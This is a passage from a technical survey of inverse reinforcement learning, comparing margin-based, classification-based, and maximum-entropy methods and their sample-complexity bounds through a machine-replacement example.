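The soft-optimal engineer with λ = 0.5 replaces a good machine 20% of the time and keeps a worn one 27% of the time. The engineer's discounted totals are about 8.4 steps with a good machine and 2.8 replacements. Always keeping a good machine and always replacing a worn one gives 8.5 and 1.5, which is better on both counts. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would reproduce the engineer's totals. An analyst who knows that good machines are desirable and replacements are not can solve the game to get a policy that beats the engineer by at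 least v*, about 0.26, under every allowed reward.

Syed and Schapire solve the game with multiplicative weights. In each round, the algorithm plans for the current weights, then lowers each feature's weight according to how well the new policy did on that feature compared with the expert. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng. Without demonstrations, setting μ_E to zero gives the policy with the best worst-case value. Adding an entropy bonus for the learner leads to likelihood fitting.

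The number of trajectories they need also depends less on k:

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where ε′ is at most ε/3, because the analysis leaves room for other errors. The factor k has disappeared because the weights add up to 1, so the error in a policy's value is no larger than the largest error in any single feature. With ten features and the same settings as before, this saves little, giving 43,000 trajectories instead of 48,000. With a hundred features, the numbers are about 60,000 and 660,000. Syed and Schapire believe that a similar analysis would work for Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, so the saving may come from the proof more than from the game.

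Neither guarantee covers the accuracy of the recovered reward. Under the final weights from the loop in the table, a replacement costs 0.64 times what a good machine earns in one step. Any cost between 0.18 and 3.2 times that amount leads to the same policy, so an engineer with a true cost of 2 would have produced the same demonstrations and the same weights. If the wear rate then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, this engineer should stop replacing worn machines, because a new one no longer lasts long enough to pay for itself, but the optimal policy under the recovered weights still replaces them.

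### Maximum margin planning

A robot crossing open country faces a new map, start and goal each time. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learn one set of weights from demonstrations on many maps. They want a planner that uses these weights to reproduce the expert's routes on new maps, and they don't claim that the expert has a reward function.

Let π_i be the demonstrated plan on map i, μ_i(π) the feature expectation of plan π on that map, and ℓ_i(π) ≥ 0 a measure of how far π departs from the demonstration. For routes, ℓ_i can be the number of places that the planner visits and the expert did not. Ratliff and colleagues minimise

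$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{\pi}\big(w\cdot\mu_i(\pi)+\ell_i(\pi)\big)-w\cdot\mu_i(\pi_i)\Big]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where κ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The expression in square brackets is the structured hinge loss. It is zero only if the demonstrated plan beats every other plan by at least that plan's ℓ. A slightly different route therefore has to be only slightly worse, and a very different one has to be much worse.

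Suppose the engineer's plan is to keep a good machine and replace a worn one, and ℓ adds 1, discounted, for each step on which another plan departs from it. With weights (1, −1), the engineer's plan is already optimal, with a value of 6.95. Never replacing has a value of 3.57 and departs from the engineer's plan on 6.43 discounted steps. These sum to 10.0, the highest total of any plan, so the hinge loss is 10.0 − 6.95 = 3.05. With weights (2, −2), the engineer's plan has a value of 13.90 and never replacing totals 13.57. No other plan's total exceeds 13.90, so the loss is zero. Doubling the weights widened the gaps between the plans' values without changing their ranking, so the penalty on ‖w‖² is needed to stop the weights from growing for no benefit.

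Computing the maximum in the hinge loss is an ordinary planning problem with a bonus added for every departure from the demonstration. Ratliff and colleagues call this loss-augmented planning. The bonus makes mistakes look better than they are, so if the planner still follows the expert's route, the weights score that route above the alternatives by some margin.

Training uses the subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with corners. If π*_i is the loss-augmented plan on map i, each step is

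$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\Big[\frac1n\sum_i\big(\mu_i(\pi_i^*)-\mu_i(\pi_i)\big)+\kappa w\Big],$$

with step size α. Features that are more common along the augmented plan than along the demonstration lose weight, and features that are less common gain it. Each step needs one planning run per map, and any fast planner will do. The alternative is a quadratic program with a constraint for every state-action pair on every map, which is too large for most route-planning problems.

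### Tests on maps and a bound for new ones

Ratliff and colleagues first tested the method on a satellite image, with features based on colour. When trained on a demonstration that followed a road, it planned routes along roads in a different part of the image. It planned routes that kept to the trees when the demonstration stayed hidden among them.

A second test used laser range readings from a helicopter. On held-out regions, the learned routes often matched the expert's, and where they differed, they still avoided buildings and grass. A classifier trained to predict the expert's next move was right 70–85% of the time but produced poor routes. Training on regions hand-labelled as low, medium or high cost provided much more explicit information but still produced worse routes than maximum margin planning.

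The theory covers two situations. In the first, maps arrive one at a time, and the learner plans a route before seeing the expert's. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, bound the total planning loss over T maps by

$$\sum_{t=1}^T h_t(w^*)+\|w^*\|\sqrt{T(1+\ln T)},$$

where h_t is the hinge loss on map t and w* is any fixed set of weights. The second term grows more slowly than T, so its share per map goes to zero. The earlier paper had proved this only for the case in which some w* has no hinge loss on any map.

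In the second situation, the maps are independent draws from one distribution, and the learner uses the average of its weights over training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new map is at most the average hinge loss during training plus √(2 log(1/δ)/T), where T is the number of training maps. For losses between 0 and 1, T = 100 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.24. This term does not grow with the length of the routes, which is an advantage over earlier bounds, but a long route across one map still counts as only one example.

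Both bounds compare the planning loss with the hinge loss, which is reassuring if some weights make the hinge loss small. If the expert often varies the route, the hinge loss may be large for all weights. In that case, the weights that minimize it may not give the best plans.

### Noisy experts

Suppose the engineer can also repair a worn machine, and replaces it 40% of the time, repairs it 30% of the time and keeps it 30% of the time. An analyst who wants to predict the engineer's action as often as possible should predict "replace". Let v_a be the score of action a. The max-margin loss for an observed action y is

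$$\max_{a}\big(\mathbf 1[a\ne y]+v_a\big)-v_y.$$

With equal scores, this loss is 1 whatever the engineer does. Raising the score of "replace" by a small t lowers the loss by t in the 40% of cases where the engineer replaces the machine and raises it by t in the other 60%, so the average loss goes up by 0.2t. Equal scores therefore minimize the population risk. They don't rank any action above another, and more data would not change this. Statisticians call such a loss inconsistent.

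Max-margin fitting would have selected "replace" if the engineer had chosen it more than half the time. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2022) extends this known condition from right-or-wrong losses to any loss that is a distance. For these losses, max-margin fitting is consistent wherever one output has a probability of at least 1/2. Without such an output, it is consistent only for distances with a special structure. Distances along a tree have this structure, including the difference between numbers on a line, but the right-or-wrong loss with three or more outputs does not.

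With two actions, one always has a probability of at least 1/2, so the original machine is safe if the analyst fits single decisions. With whole plans, every option may have a probability below 1/2. An engineer who makes the right choice 95% of the time, independently at each step, gets twenty steps in a row right only 36% of the time. Ratliff and colleagues' loss for routes is the number of places only the planner visits. This loss isn't symmetric when routes differ in length, so the theorems do not show whether it is safe. Ratliff and colleagues' experiments suggest that it works when demonstrations are fairly consistent.

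Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020), in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, repair the loss by changing the margin. In the form for general scores, the new loss is

$$\max_{q}\Big(\min_{z}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim q}[L(z,a)]+\sum_a q(a)\,v_a\Big)-v_y,$$

where L(z,a) is the cost of predicting z when the truth is a. The old loss compares y with the single most threatening alternative. The new one compares it with a probability distribution q over all actions, and the margin is the smallest expected cost that any prediction could achieve against q. If q is spread out, some cost is unavoidable and the margin is large. If q is concentrated on one action, the margin is close to zero.

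For the engineer with three options, equal scores now give an average loss of 0.67. Raising the score of "replace" by 1 lowers the loss to its minimum, 0.60, so the fit picks the most frequent action. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that this holds for general L. They also show that, under a mild condition on L, the excess cost of the predictions is at most a constant times the excess of the fitted loss. Their algorithm's error shrinks like 1/√n. They tested the method on classification, sequence prediction and ranking, but not on planning, where maximising over q could be much harder than calling a route planner.

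### Reducing the problem to classification

All the methods that compare policies or plans have to solve a planning problem in every round. Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, avoid this with an algorithm called SCIRL. With a linear reward θ·φ(s), the expert's Q-function is

$$Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)=\theta\cdot\mu_E(s,a),$$

where μ_E(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of features after taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. A classifier that scores actions by θ·μ_E(s,a) and learns to predict the expert's action has therefore also learned reward weights. The analyst estimates μ_E(s,a) once, which means evaluating one policy, and never has to find an optimal one.

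Klein and colleagues bound how far the expert is from optimal under the recovered reward R:

$$\mathbb E\big[V^*_R-V^{\pi_E}_R\big]\le\frac{C_f}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar\varepsilon_Q+\varepsilon_c\,\frac{2\gamma\|R\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The expectation is over the states that the expert visits in the long run. ε_c is the share of those states in which the classifier predicts the wrong action, and ε̄_Q is the error from estimating μ_E(s,a). The coefficient C_f measures how much more often some other policy could visit a state than the expert does. C_f is about 4.2 for the engineer who keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, because never replacing machines leads to many more worn ones. If μ_E(s,a) is exact and the largest reward is 1, a classification error of 1% gives a bound of 7.6, compared with a largest possible return of 10. At γ = 0.9, the bound is informative only when the classifier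 is almost perfect.

The zero reward satisfies the bound trivially, but a classifier with θ = 0 does no better than guessing, so training is unlikely to return it. A more practical difficulty is that recorded demonstrations do not show what happens after actions the expert avoids. Klein and colleagues suggest treating such an action as a one-step delay, after which everything continues as if the expert had acted. They say their bound does not cover this shortcut, although it worked in a driving simulator.

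*Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) introduces RCAL, a method that does not need features of the reward. RCAL fits a score q(s,a) with a large-margin classifier and treats the score as a Q-function. Each recorded transition from s to s′ then implies a reward of q(s,a) − γ max q(s′,·), and RCAL penalises the average size of these implied rewards. The penalty uses information about the dynamics that a plain classifier ignores. It also makes the objective non-convex, so training may stop at a poor solution.

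The penalty rests on the assumption that most steps have a reward near zero. This assumption suits a task with a distant goal better than it suits the machine, which has a nonzero reward at most steps. In an earlier comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), plain classification did well when rewards were frequent, and inverse reinforcement learning did better when they were sparse. This supports using reward-based methods for tasks with distant goals.

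### Recovering a reward that makes the expert optimal

Komanduru and Honorio return to single actions and state-only rewards, and prove a guarantee about the reward itself. They assume that the analyst knows the expert's policy but has to estimate the dynamics from samples. They aim to recover any reward in the feasible set under the true dynamics, which need not be the expert's actual reward.

They sort problems by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the vectors F, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If the origin is outside the hull, some reward makes the expert's policy strictly optimal. If it is on the boundary, some non-zero reward makes the policy optimal, but never strictly. If it is in the interior, only the zero reward works. This last case can't literally occur, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal. It is better read as the case where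 only constant rewards work, which is the situation of the engineer who keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one. No number of samples will produce an informative state-only reward for this engineer.

When the origin is outside the hull, the margin β is the largest number for which some reward R* with ‖R*‖₁ = 1 satisfies F·R* ≥ β for every F. Komanduru and Honorio then solve

$$\min_R\|R\|_1\quad\text{subject to }\hat F_{s,a}\cdot R\ge1\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a\neq\pi(s),$$

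where F̂ is F computed from the estimated dynamics. This is a support vector machine with an L1 penalty. The constraints exclude the zero reward, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a constant like c in Ng and Russell's program.

The proof that small estimation errors are harmless has three steps. Suppose every entry of F̂ is within ε of the corresponding entry of F, with ε < β.

1. The ideal reward still has a margin on the estimated problem, F̂·R* ≥ β − ε, so R*/(β − ε) satisfies all the constraints.
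2. The solution R̂ has the smallest norm of all rewards that satisfy them, so ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − ε).
3. On the true problem, F·R̂ ≥ F̂·R̂ − ε‖R̂‖₁ ≥ 1 − ε/(β − ε), which is at least zero if ε ≤ β/2.

An error of up to half the margin therefore leaves the expert's policy optimal under the recovered reward. To turn this into a number of samples, Komanduru and Honorio bound how errors in the transition probabilities carry over to F. If each state-action pair has at most d possible next states and the start leads to every state in one step with probability at least α,

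$$m\;\ge\;\frac{64}{\alpha\beta^2}\Big(\frac{(d-1)\gamma+1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)^2\log\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}$$

samples are enough with probability at least 1 − δ. The published rate is thus d² log(|S||A|)/β². The first preprint by Komanduru and Honorio had |S|² in place of d², which is much worse for a large problem in which each action leads to only a few states.

### Why the bound is so large

The engineer who always replaces the machine has a margin of β = 0.2, achieved for instance by a reward of 1 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one. A good machine wears out with probability 0.2 when kept, so α = 0.2. With d = |S| = 2, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.7 billion samples.

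Seventeen observations can be enough. Three of the four state-action pairs have a certain outcome, so one observation of each settles them. The fourth, keeping a good machine, has an uncertain outcome. If the estimated wear rate is q̂, the estimated vectors are (q̂, −q̂) and (1, −1), and for any q̂ above zero the program correctly returns a higher reward for a good machine than for a worn one. The analyst therefore only has to see a good machine wear out once, and 14 observations of keeping a good machine are enough to see this with 95% probability.

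Most of the excess comes from how the proof bounds the error in F. It expands (I − γP)⁻¹ into a sum of powers of P and bounds the error in each power in proportion to the exponent. But two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, and when the engineer always replaces the machine, all powers of P are identical. For the machine, the proof's bound on the error in F is up to 380 times the error in the transition probabilities, whereas an error in q̂ changes F by exactly the same amount. The sample size depends on the square of this factor, so removing it would reduce 1.7 billion to about 11,500. The rest of the excess comes from using inequalities that don't take into account which outcomes are certain, and from requiring q̂ to be accurate to within 0.1 when its sign is enough.

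The bound depends strongly on the discount factor because it contains 1/(1−γ)⁴. For the same engineer, the bound falls to about 85,000 at γ = 0.1. Komanduru and Honorio ran their experiments at this γ, with β of about 0.0032, on random problems with either five states and five actions or seven of each. For the larger problems, |S|² log(|S||A|)/β² is about 19 million. Their method reached 100% success shortly after the predicted number of samples, while Ng and Russell's linear program and three other methods did much worse. The linear program maximises a sum of leads, so it may leave a lead of zero in one state, which a small estimation error can turn negative. Some of the other methods have different aims, such as matching the expert's value, and this test does not show that they fail at those.

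These samples are separate from the expert's demonstrations. In the experiments, they came from trajectories with random actions, which show what every action does. If an engineer always replaces the machine, the logs don't show what happens when it is kept, so the analyst would need test runs or another engineer's logs.

An analyst seldom knows β beforehand but can check the recovered reward afterwards. Step 3 of the proof shows that the reward is valid if ‖R̂‖₁ ≤ 1/ε, and both quantities are available from the data. However, the check uses the loose error bound, so for the machine it would succeed only after about 420 million samples.

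Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how few samples any method could manage with. They construct a family of problems with two actions and nearly identical dynamics, in which no problem's reward is valid for another. To find a valid reward, a method has to identify the problem. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then shows that any method is wrong at least half the time unless the samples carry enough information to tell the problems apart. This takes on the order of

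$$\frac{\log|S|}{|S|^2\beta^2}$$

samples. The abstract gives the bound as |S| log |S|, which is the special case in which β shrinks like |S|^(−3/2).

Both bounds grow like 1/β², so halving the margin quadruples them. They differ by a factor of about |S|⁴ when every action can lead to every state. For seven states and β = 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples, compared with the 19 million above. In Komanduru and Honorio's simulations, every method succeeded less than half the time near the lower bound and began to improve only well above it.

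## Fitting a reward by likelihood or by a min-max game

Margin methods can fail when the expert's choices vary too much. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by assigning a probability to every plan, instead of requiring the demonstrated plan to have a higher reward than the alternatives.

### Probabilities for whole routes

Suppose first that every action has a certain outcome. In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues look for a probability distribution over paths whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do, and they choose the one with the highest entropy, because it favours no path more than the matching requires. Solving this problem with Lagrange multipliers gives

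$$P(\tau)=\frac{\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))}{Z(w)},$$

where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along path τ and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is one multiplier for each matched feature, and together they serve as the reward weights w. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is the soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, provided the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic.

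In an older model, the probability of each action depends on the best plan available after it. This model can disagree with maximum entropy. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two share their first road. The older model splits drivers equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Under maximum entropy, each route gets a third, because the entropy bonus makes the shared road worth slightly more for leaving a choice for later.

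Ziebart and colleagues trained both models on a fifth of their usable taxi trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. The maximum entropy routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the driver's route, compared with 77.3% for the older model and 75.3% for maximum margin planning. The differences are statistically significant but small. Predicting the fastest route achieved 72.4%.

### When outcomes are random

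A machine that wears out at random needs a more careful model. Suppose an engineer starts with a good machine and makes two decisions, without discounting. Each step that begins with a good machine earns 5, each replacement costs 1, and λ = 1. At the first step, replacing the machine raises the probability of having a good one at the second step from 0.8 to 1. The expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which equals the cost of replacement, so a soft-optimal engineer replaces the machine half the time. At the second step, replacement has no later benefit, so the engineer replaces the machine 27% of the time, whether it is good or worn.

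For random dynamics, the 2008 paper multiplies the path formula by the transition probabilities. Without common factors, keeping the machine has weight 0.8e⁵ + 0.2 ≈ 119 and replacing it has weight e⁴ ≈ 55, so the formula predicts replacement at the first step only 31% of the time. The formula averages exponentials of rewards, so the lucky outcome dominates the average. Gleave and Toyer describe the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking.

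*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) fixes this by measuring the entropy of each action given only what the agent has seen so far. The sum of these entropies is the causal entropy. Maximising it while matching the expert's average features gives the soft-optimal policy, with the same equations for Q and V as before.

They also give a justification that does not assume experts actually choose at random. If an analyst knows only the dynamics and the expert's average features, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss of any method for predicting the expert's actions.

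A simulated test used five noisy demonstrations of hovering a helicopter, each 100 steps long. Maximum margin planning produced a poor controller because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The controller based on costs learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

### Two losses for one model

An analyst can fit the soft-optimal model in two ways. The first is maximum likelihood, which minimises

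$$\ell_{\mathrm{ML}}(w;\tau)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_w(a_t|s_t),$$

where π_w is the soft-optimal policy for weights w. The second uses the best achievable value of reward plus entropy,

$$J^*(w)=\max_\pi\big[w\cdot\mu(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)\big],$$

where μ(π) is the feature expectation, here without discounting, and Ent(π) is the causal entropy. The min-max loss of a trajectory is this value minus the demonstrated return:

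$$\ell_{\mathrm{MM}}(w;\tau)=J^*(w)-w\cdot\phi(\tau).$$

The name comes from the game that results when the analyst averages this loss over the sample and minimises it:

$$\min_w\max_\pi\;\big[w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\hat\mu_E)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)\big].$$

One player chooses a policy to outperform the demonstrations, and the other chooses weights under which the demonstrations fall short by as little as possible. Syed and Schapire's game, described in the section on margins, has no entropy term and fixes the signs of the weights. With λ = 1, the expression in brackets is also the Lagrangian of the maximum causal entropy problem, so solving the game also solves that problem.

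The gradient of the min-max loss is simple. For any fixed policy, w·μ(π) + λEnt(π) is linear in w with slope μ(π). J* is the largest of these linear functions, so its slope at w is the slope of the one that attains the maximum, which belongs to π_w. Therefore

$$\nabla\hat L_{\mathrm{MM}}(w)=\mu(\pi_w)-\hat\mu_E.$$

As in maximum margin planning, the updates lower the weight of features that the planner collects more often than the expert. Here the updates stop when the planner's feature expectations match the expert's.

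In the two-step machine example, an engineer with zero weights replaces half of all machines at each step, an average of 1.0 replacements per trajectory. The expert averages 0.77, so the first update makes replacing less attractive. The fitted engineer then replaces fewer machines at the first step and has fewer good ones at the second step than the expert, so later updates raise the weight on good machines.

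With discounting, the gradient uses discounted features, and the matching likelihood multiplies the log-probability of the action at step t by γᵗ. Gleave and Toyer point out that the resulting sum is no longer the logarithm of a normalised probability.

### The difference between the losses is luck

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour connect the two losses with an identity that holds for every trajectory. It follows from the equation λ log π_w(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which also gave the set of compatible rewards. Define the luck at step t as

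$$\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb E[V(s_{t+1})\,|\,s_t,a_t],$$

with δ₀ = V(s₁) − J*(w) for the luck of the starting state. The value after the last step is zero. Each action's loss is then

$$-\lambda\log\pi_w(a_t|s_t)=V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})-r(s_t,a_t)+\delta_t.$$

When we add up the steps, all the values except the first cancel, which leaves

$$\lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{ML}}(w;\tau)=\ell_{\mathrm{MM}}(w;\tau)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t.$$

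In two logs, the engineer keeps the machine both times. The machine stays good in the first log but wears out after the first step in the second. The engineer makes the same decisions with the same probabilities, so both logs have a negative log-likelihood of 1.006. Their min-max losses are 0.006 and 5.006, because the wear reduces the reward by 5. Each min-max loss is the negative log-likelihood minus the luck term, which is +1 for the first log and −4 for the second.

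Given the state and the action, luck averages zero. Wear happens with probability 0.2, so the average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. This holds however the expert chooses actions, so the expected min-max loss equals λ times the expected negative log-likelihood even when no reward in the class fits the expert. With unlimited data, both losses therefore select the same reward. When the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, every luck term is zero, so the losses also agree on any sample.

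The two methods also agree on any sample if the reward class consists of rewards of the form λ log p(a|s), one for each policy p in some class. Every state then has a value of zero, so no luck can arise, and min-max fitting amounts to behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood. Reward A in the earlier example has this form.

The identity also implies that the excess risk of the min-max loss is λ times the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution over whole trajectories and the fitted policy's. A reward that is nearly optimal in this loss therefore predicts trajectories nearly as well as any reward in the class can.

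### Why only one of them stays convex

Every local minimum of a convex loss is global, so gradient descent can find the best fit. The min-max loss is always convex in the reward, since J* is a maximum of linear functions and the demonstrated return is linear. The negative log-likelihood adds the luck terms, which subtract the values of states that could have followed an action but did not. Values are convex functions of the reward, so subtracting them can make the total non-convex.

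Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem with states x and y in which this happens. The agent starts in x. Action a always leads to y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. Rewards come only at the second step, where taking a earns θ_x in state x and θ_y in state y. The data consist of a single trajectory in which the agent takes b, lands in y and takes a. The first two rows below are candidate rewards, and the third is their midpoint. The min-max losses follow from the identity.

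| Reward (θ_x, θ_y) | Negative log-likelihood | Min-max loss | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| (−1, 3) | 1.64 | 0.28 | 1.37 |

The halfway reward has a lower min-max loss than the reward at either end, but a higher likelihood loss. The likelihood loss is therefore not convex, and an optimiser that descends it could get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. This may not happen in a particular problem, but convexity would have ruled it out.

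### Where the 1/n rate comes from

Now suppose the reward is linear in d features and the analyst has n independent trajectories. Let w* be the weights with the lowest population risk, ŵ the fitted weights, and e = μ̂_E − μ_E the sampling error in the expert's average features. J*(w) doesn't depend on the data, so

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{MM}}(w)=L_{\mathrm{MM}}(w)-w\cdot e.$$

The sample only tilts the population risk. As ŵ does at least as well as w* on the sample,

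$$L_{\mathrm{MM}}(\hat w)-L_{\mathrm{MM}}(w^*)\le(\hat w-w^*)\cdot e.$$

A simple next step is to bound the distance between ŵ and w* by the diameter of the set of allowed weights. The excess risk then shrinks like 1/√n, because the error e does. Earlier guarantees such as Syed and Schapire's have the same slow rate and also grow with the square of the horizon, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note.

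Curvature gives a better bound. At an interior minimum, the gradient of the population risk at ŵ equals e. Let H be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of J* at w*. Then H(ŵ − w*) ≈ e, so the distance from ŵ to w* also shrinks like 1/√n, and its product with e shrinks like 1/n.

The Hessian equals λ times the Fisher information, which measures how strongly trajectory probabilities respond to the weights. This curvature is small in directions that barely affect behaviour and zero in directions that leave it unchanged, such as potential shaping. The analyst should drop the zero directions before fitting. In the two-step problem, adding 1 to the weight on good machines changes the log-odds of replacing by only 0.2, and only at the first step, while adding 1 to the weight on replacements changes them by 1 at both steps. The curvatures are about 0.01 for the first weight and 0.45 for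 the second, so the same logs give a much more precise estimate of the second.

For this reason Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the squared parameter error as (ŵ − w*)ᵀH(ŵ − w*), which gives little weight to directions that hardly matter for behaviour. Classical large-sample theory predicts that

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat w-w^*)^{\top}H(\hat w-w^*)\big]\approx\frac{d_*}{n},\qquad d_*=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1}),$$

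where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals φ(τ) under the expert. The number d_* is called the effective dimension. The expected excess risk is about half as large, d_*/(2n), and dividing by λ turns it into a divergence.

If the dynamics are deterministic and the model is well specified, Σ equals λH and d_* equals λd. The expected divergence from the expert's trajectories is then about d/(2n). With d = 5 parameters and n = 100 trajectories, it is 0.025 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). This divergence is for the entire trajectory and does not grow with its length. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a fit with this divergence assigns to any event, such as "more than three replacements", is off by at most 11 percentage points.

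### What random outcomes cost

Under stochastic dynamics, Σ includes variation unrelated to the expert's choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour split Σ into a part from the actions and a part from the outcomes. In the well-specified case, the first part still contributes λd to the effective dimension of the min-max loss, and the second part adds to it. Maximum likelihood is unaffected by the variation from outcomes, and its effective dimension is d, which needs no division by λ.

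The min-max fit can need many more trajectories than maximum likelihood. In the two-step problem, d = 2 but d_* is about 20, so it needs about ten times as many for the same expected divergence. To reach 0.01 nats, it needs about 1,000 instead of 100.

The min-max fit is less precise here because it uses only two averages, the number of steps with a good machine and the number of replacements. If the engineer replaces a share p of machines at the first step, a share 0.8 + 0.2p will be good at the second. The fit infers p from this share, which multiplies any sampling error by five. With 100 trajectories, its estimate of p has a standard error of 0.15. Maximum likelihood has a standard error of 0.05 because it uses the number of machines replaced at the first step, which the log records directly.

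An unlucky sample can also make matching impossible. If fewer than 80 of the 100 sampled machines are good at the second step, no policy has an expected result that low, so the fitted weights end up at the edge of the allowed set.

In a 2008 footnote, Ziebart and colleagues wrote that removing the variance due to random transitions makes better use of limited data, but that the resulting log-likelihood isn't convex. They suggested fitting the model to the recorded feature averages first, then running the fitted policy to improve those averages, and repeating.

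### How many trajectories before the bound applies

The approximation H(ŵ − w*) ≈ e assumes that the curvature is about the same at ŵ as at w*. If the loss were steep near w* but almost flat a little further away, a small tilt could move the minimum very far.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule this out with a property called pseudo-self-concordance, which means that the third derivative of the loss is at most a constant times the second. The curvature therefore cannot change quickly relative to its own size. Between two weight vectors a distance D apart, the curvature changes by at most a factor of exp(BD/λ). The constant B bounds how far the expert's actions, over a whole trajectory, can shift the expected feature totals from the policy's average. Under deterministic dynamics, B can be set to twice the largest feature total. The general bound for stochastic dynamics is T times larger.

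Close to w*, this keeps the curvature within a factor of e of its value there. The sample must be large enough to put ŵ in that region. Writing h for the smallest eigenvalue of H and b for the largest possible length of the feature total, the condition is, up to a constant,

$$n\;\gtrsim\;\frac{B}{\lambda h}\,\log\frac1\delta\;\max\Big(\frac{B\,d_*}{\lambda},\,b\Big).$$

Once n is this large, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared parameter error is at most of order d_* log(1/δ)/n plus a term that shrinks like 1/n². Unlike an earlier guarantee for recovering the weights, this one doesn't require the expert to visit every state.

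For the two-step problem, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 1.4 million trajectories at δ = 0.05. This minimum is large mostly because h is only 0.004, as the weight on good machines has so little effect on behaviour. The large-sample formula is probably accurate with far fewer trajectories. With 1,000, the min-max estimates of both replacement rates have standard errors of about 0.05.

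A second version of the theorem has no minimum sample size, but its constants are larger because they account for the largest change in curvature anywhere in the set of allowed weights. In the two-step problem, with the weight vector's length limited to 6, this version needs about 74,000 trajectories to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. The large-sample formula gives an average divergence of 0.1 nats with about 100 trajectories. Simulating the fit or using the large-sample formula would be better for planning a study.

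### A limit for every estimator

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can beat the 1/n rate for the squared parameter error, even if the analyst already knows that the true weights are very close to some w₀. For any w₀ and large enough n, every estimator has a squared error of at least cλd/n, with probability at least 1/2, for some true weights very close to w₀.

The proof places at least 8^d candidate weight vectors around w₀, at distances of order √(λd/n). They are far enough apart that a very accurate estimate would identify the right one, but close enough that n trajectories carry too little information to tell them apart. The bound then follows from Fano's inequality, which Komanduru and Honorio also used.

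For deterministic dynamics and a well-specified model, the lower and upper bounds match up to constants and logarithmic factors. The constant in the lower bound's proof is about 0.00014, so for five parameters and 100 trajectories the bound guarantees a minimum error some 7,000 times smaller than the large-sample average. The theorem therefore establishes the rate but does not determine how many demonstrations an analyst needs. Under stochastic dynamics, the bounds can even scale differently with d, because the upper bound contains d_* and the lower bound contains only λd.

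### Experts outside the model

Suppose that at the second and last step the engineer replaces 20% of good machines and 90% of worn ones. No weights on the two features can reproduce this, because the model gives both kinds of machine the same replacement rate at that step. If the engineer still replaces half the machines at the first step, the best fit keeps the earlier weights, about 5 and −1, and gives both kinds a replacement rate of 27% at the second. Its divergence from the engineer's behavior is 0.10 nats, and more data cannot reduce it.

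The guarantees for the min-max loss still hold in such cases, but they concern the best available weights. In the version without a minimum sample size, the divergence from the expert is at most the smallest divergence in the class plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Maximum likelihood also has a guarantee for every sample size, but only for the squared Hellinger distance. When the model is wrong, this guarantee depends on the largest ratio between the expert's and the best fit's trajectory probabilities, which can be infinite.

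A poor fit to trajectories can be harmless if the analyst only wants a good return. The best fit here matches the engineer's average numbers of good steps and replacements, so it earns the same return under any reward linear in these two features. It would do worse under a reward that penalises, for example, leaving a worn machine in service at the end.

The 1/n rate does not extend to the return. When the true reward is in the class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the performance gap directly by the error in the average features, which shrinks like 1/√n, plus λ times the largest difference in entropy between policies. Lowering λ in proportion to 1/√n makes the second term shrink at the same rate. Behaviour cloning has comparable guarantees under different assumptions about which policies are simple to represent.

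### Finding the minimum

So far, ŵ has been the exact minimiser of the empirical risk. Computing it is a separate problem. Each exact gradient requires the soft-optimal policy for the current weights, and in a large problem that means training a new policy after every change in the reward.

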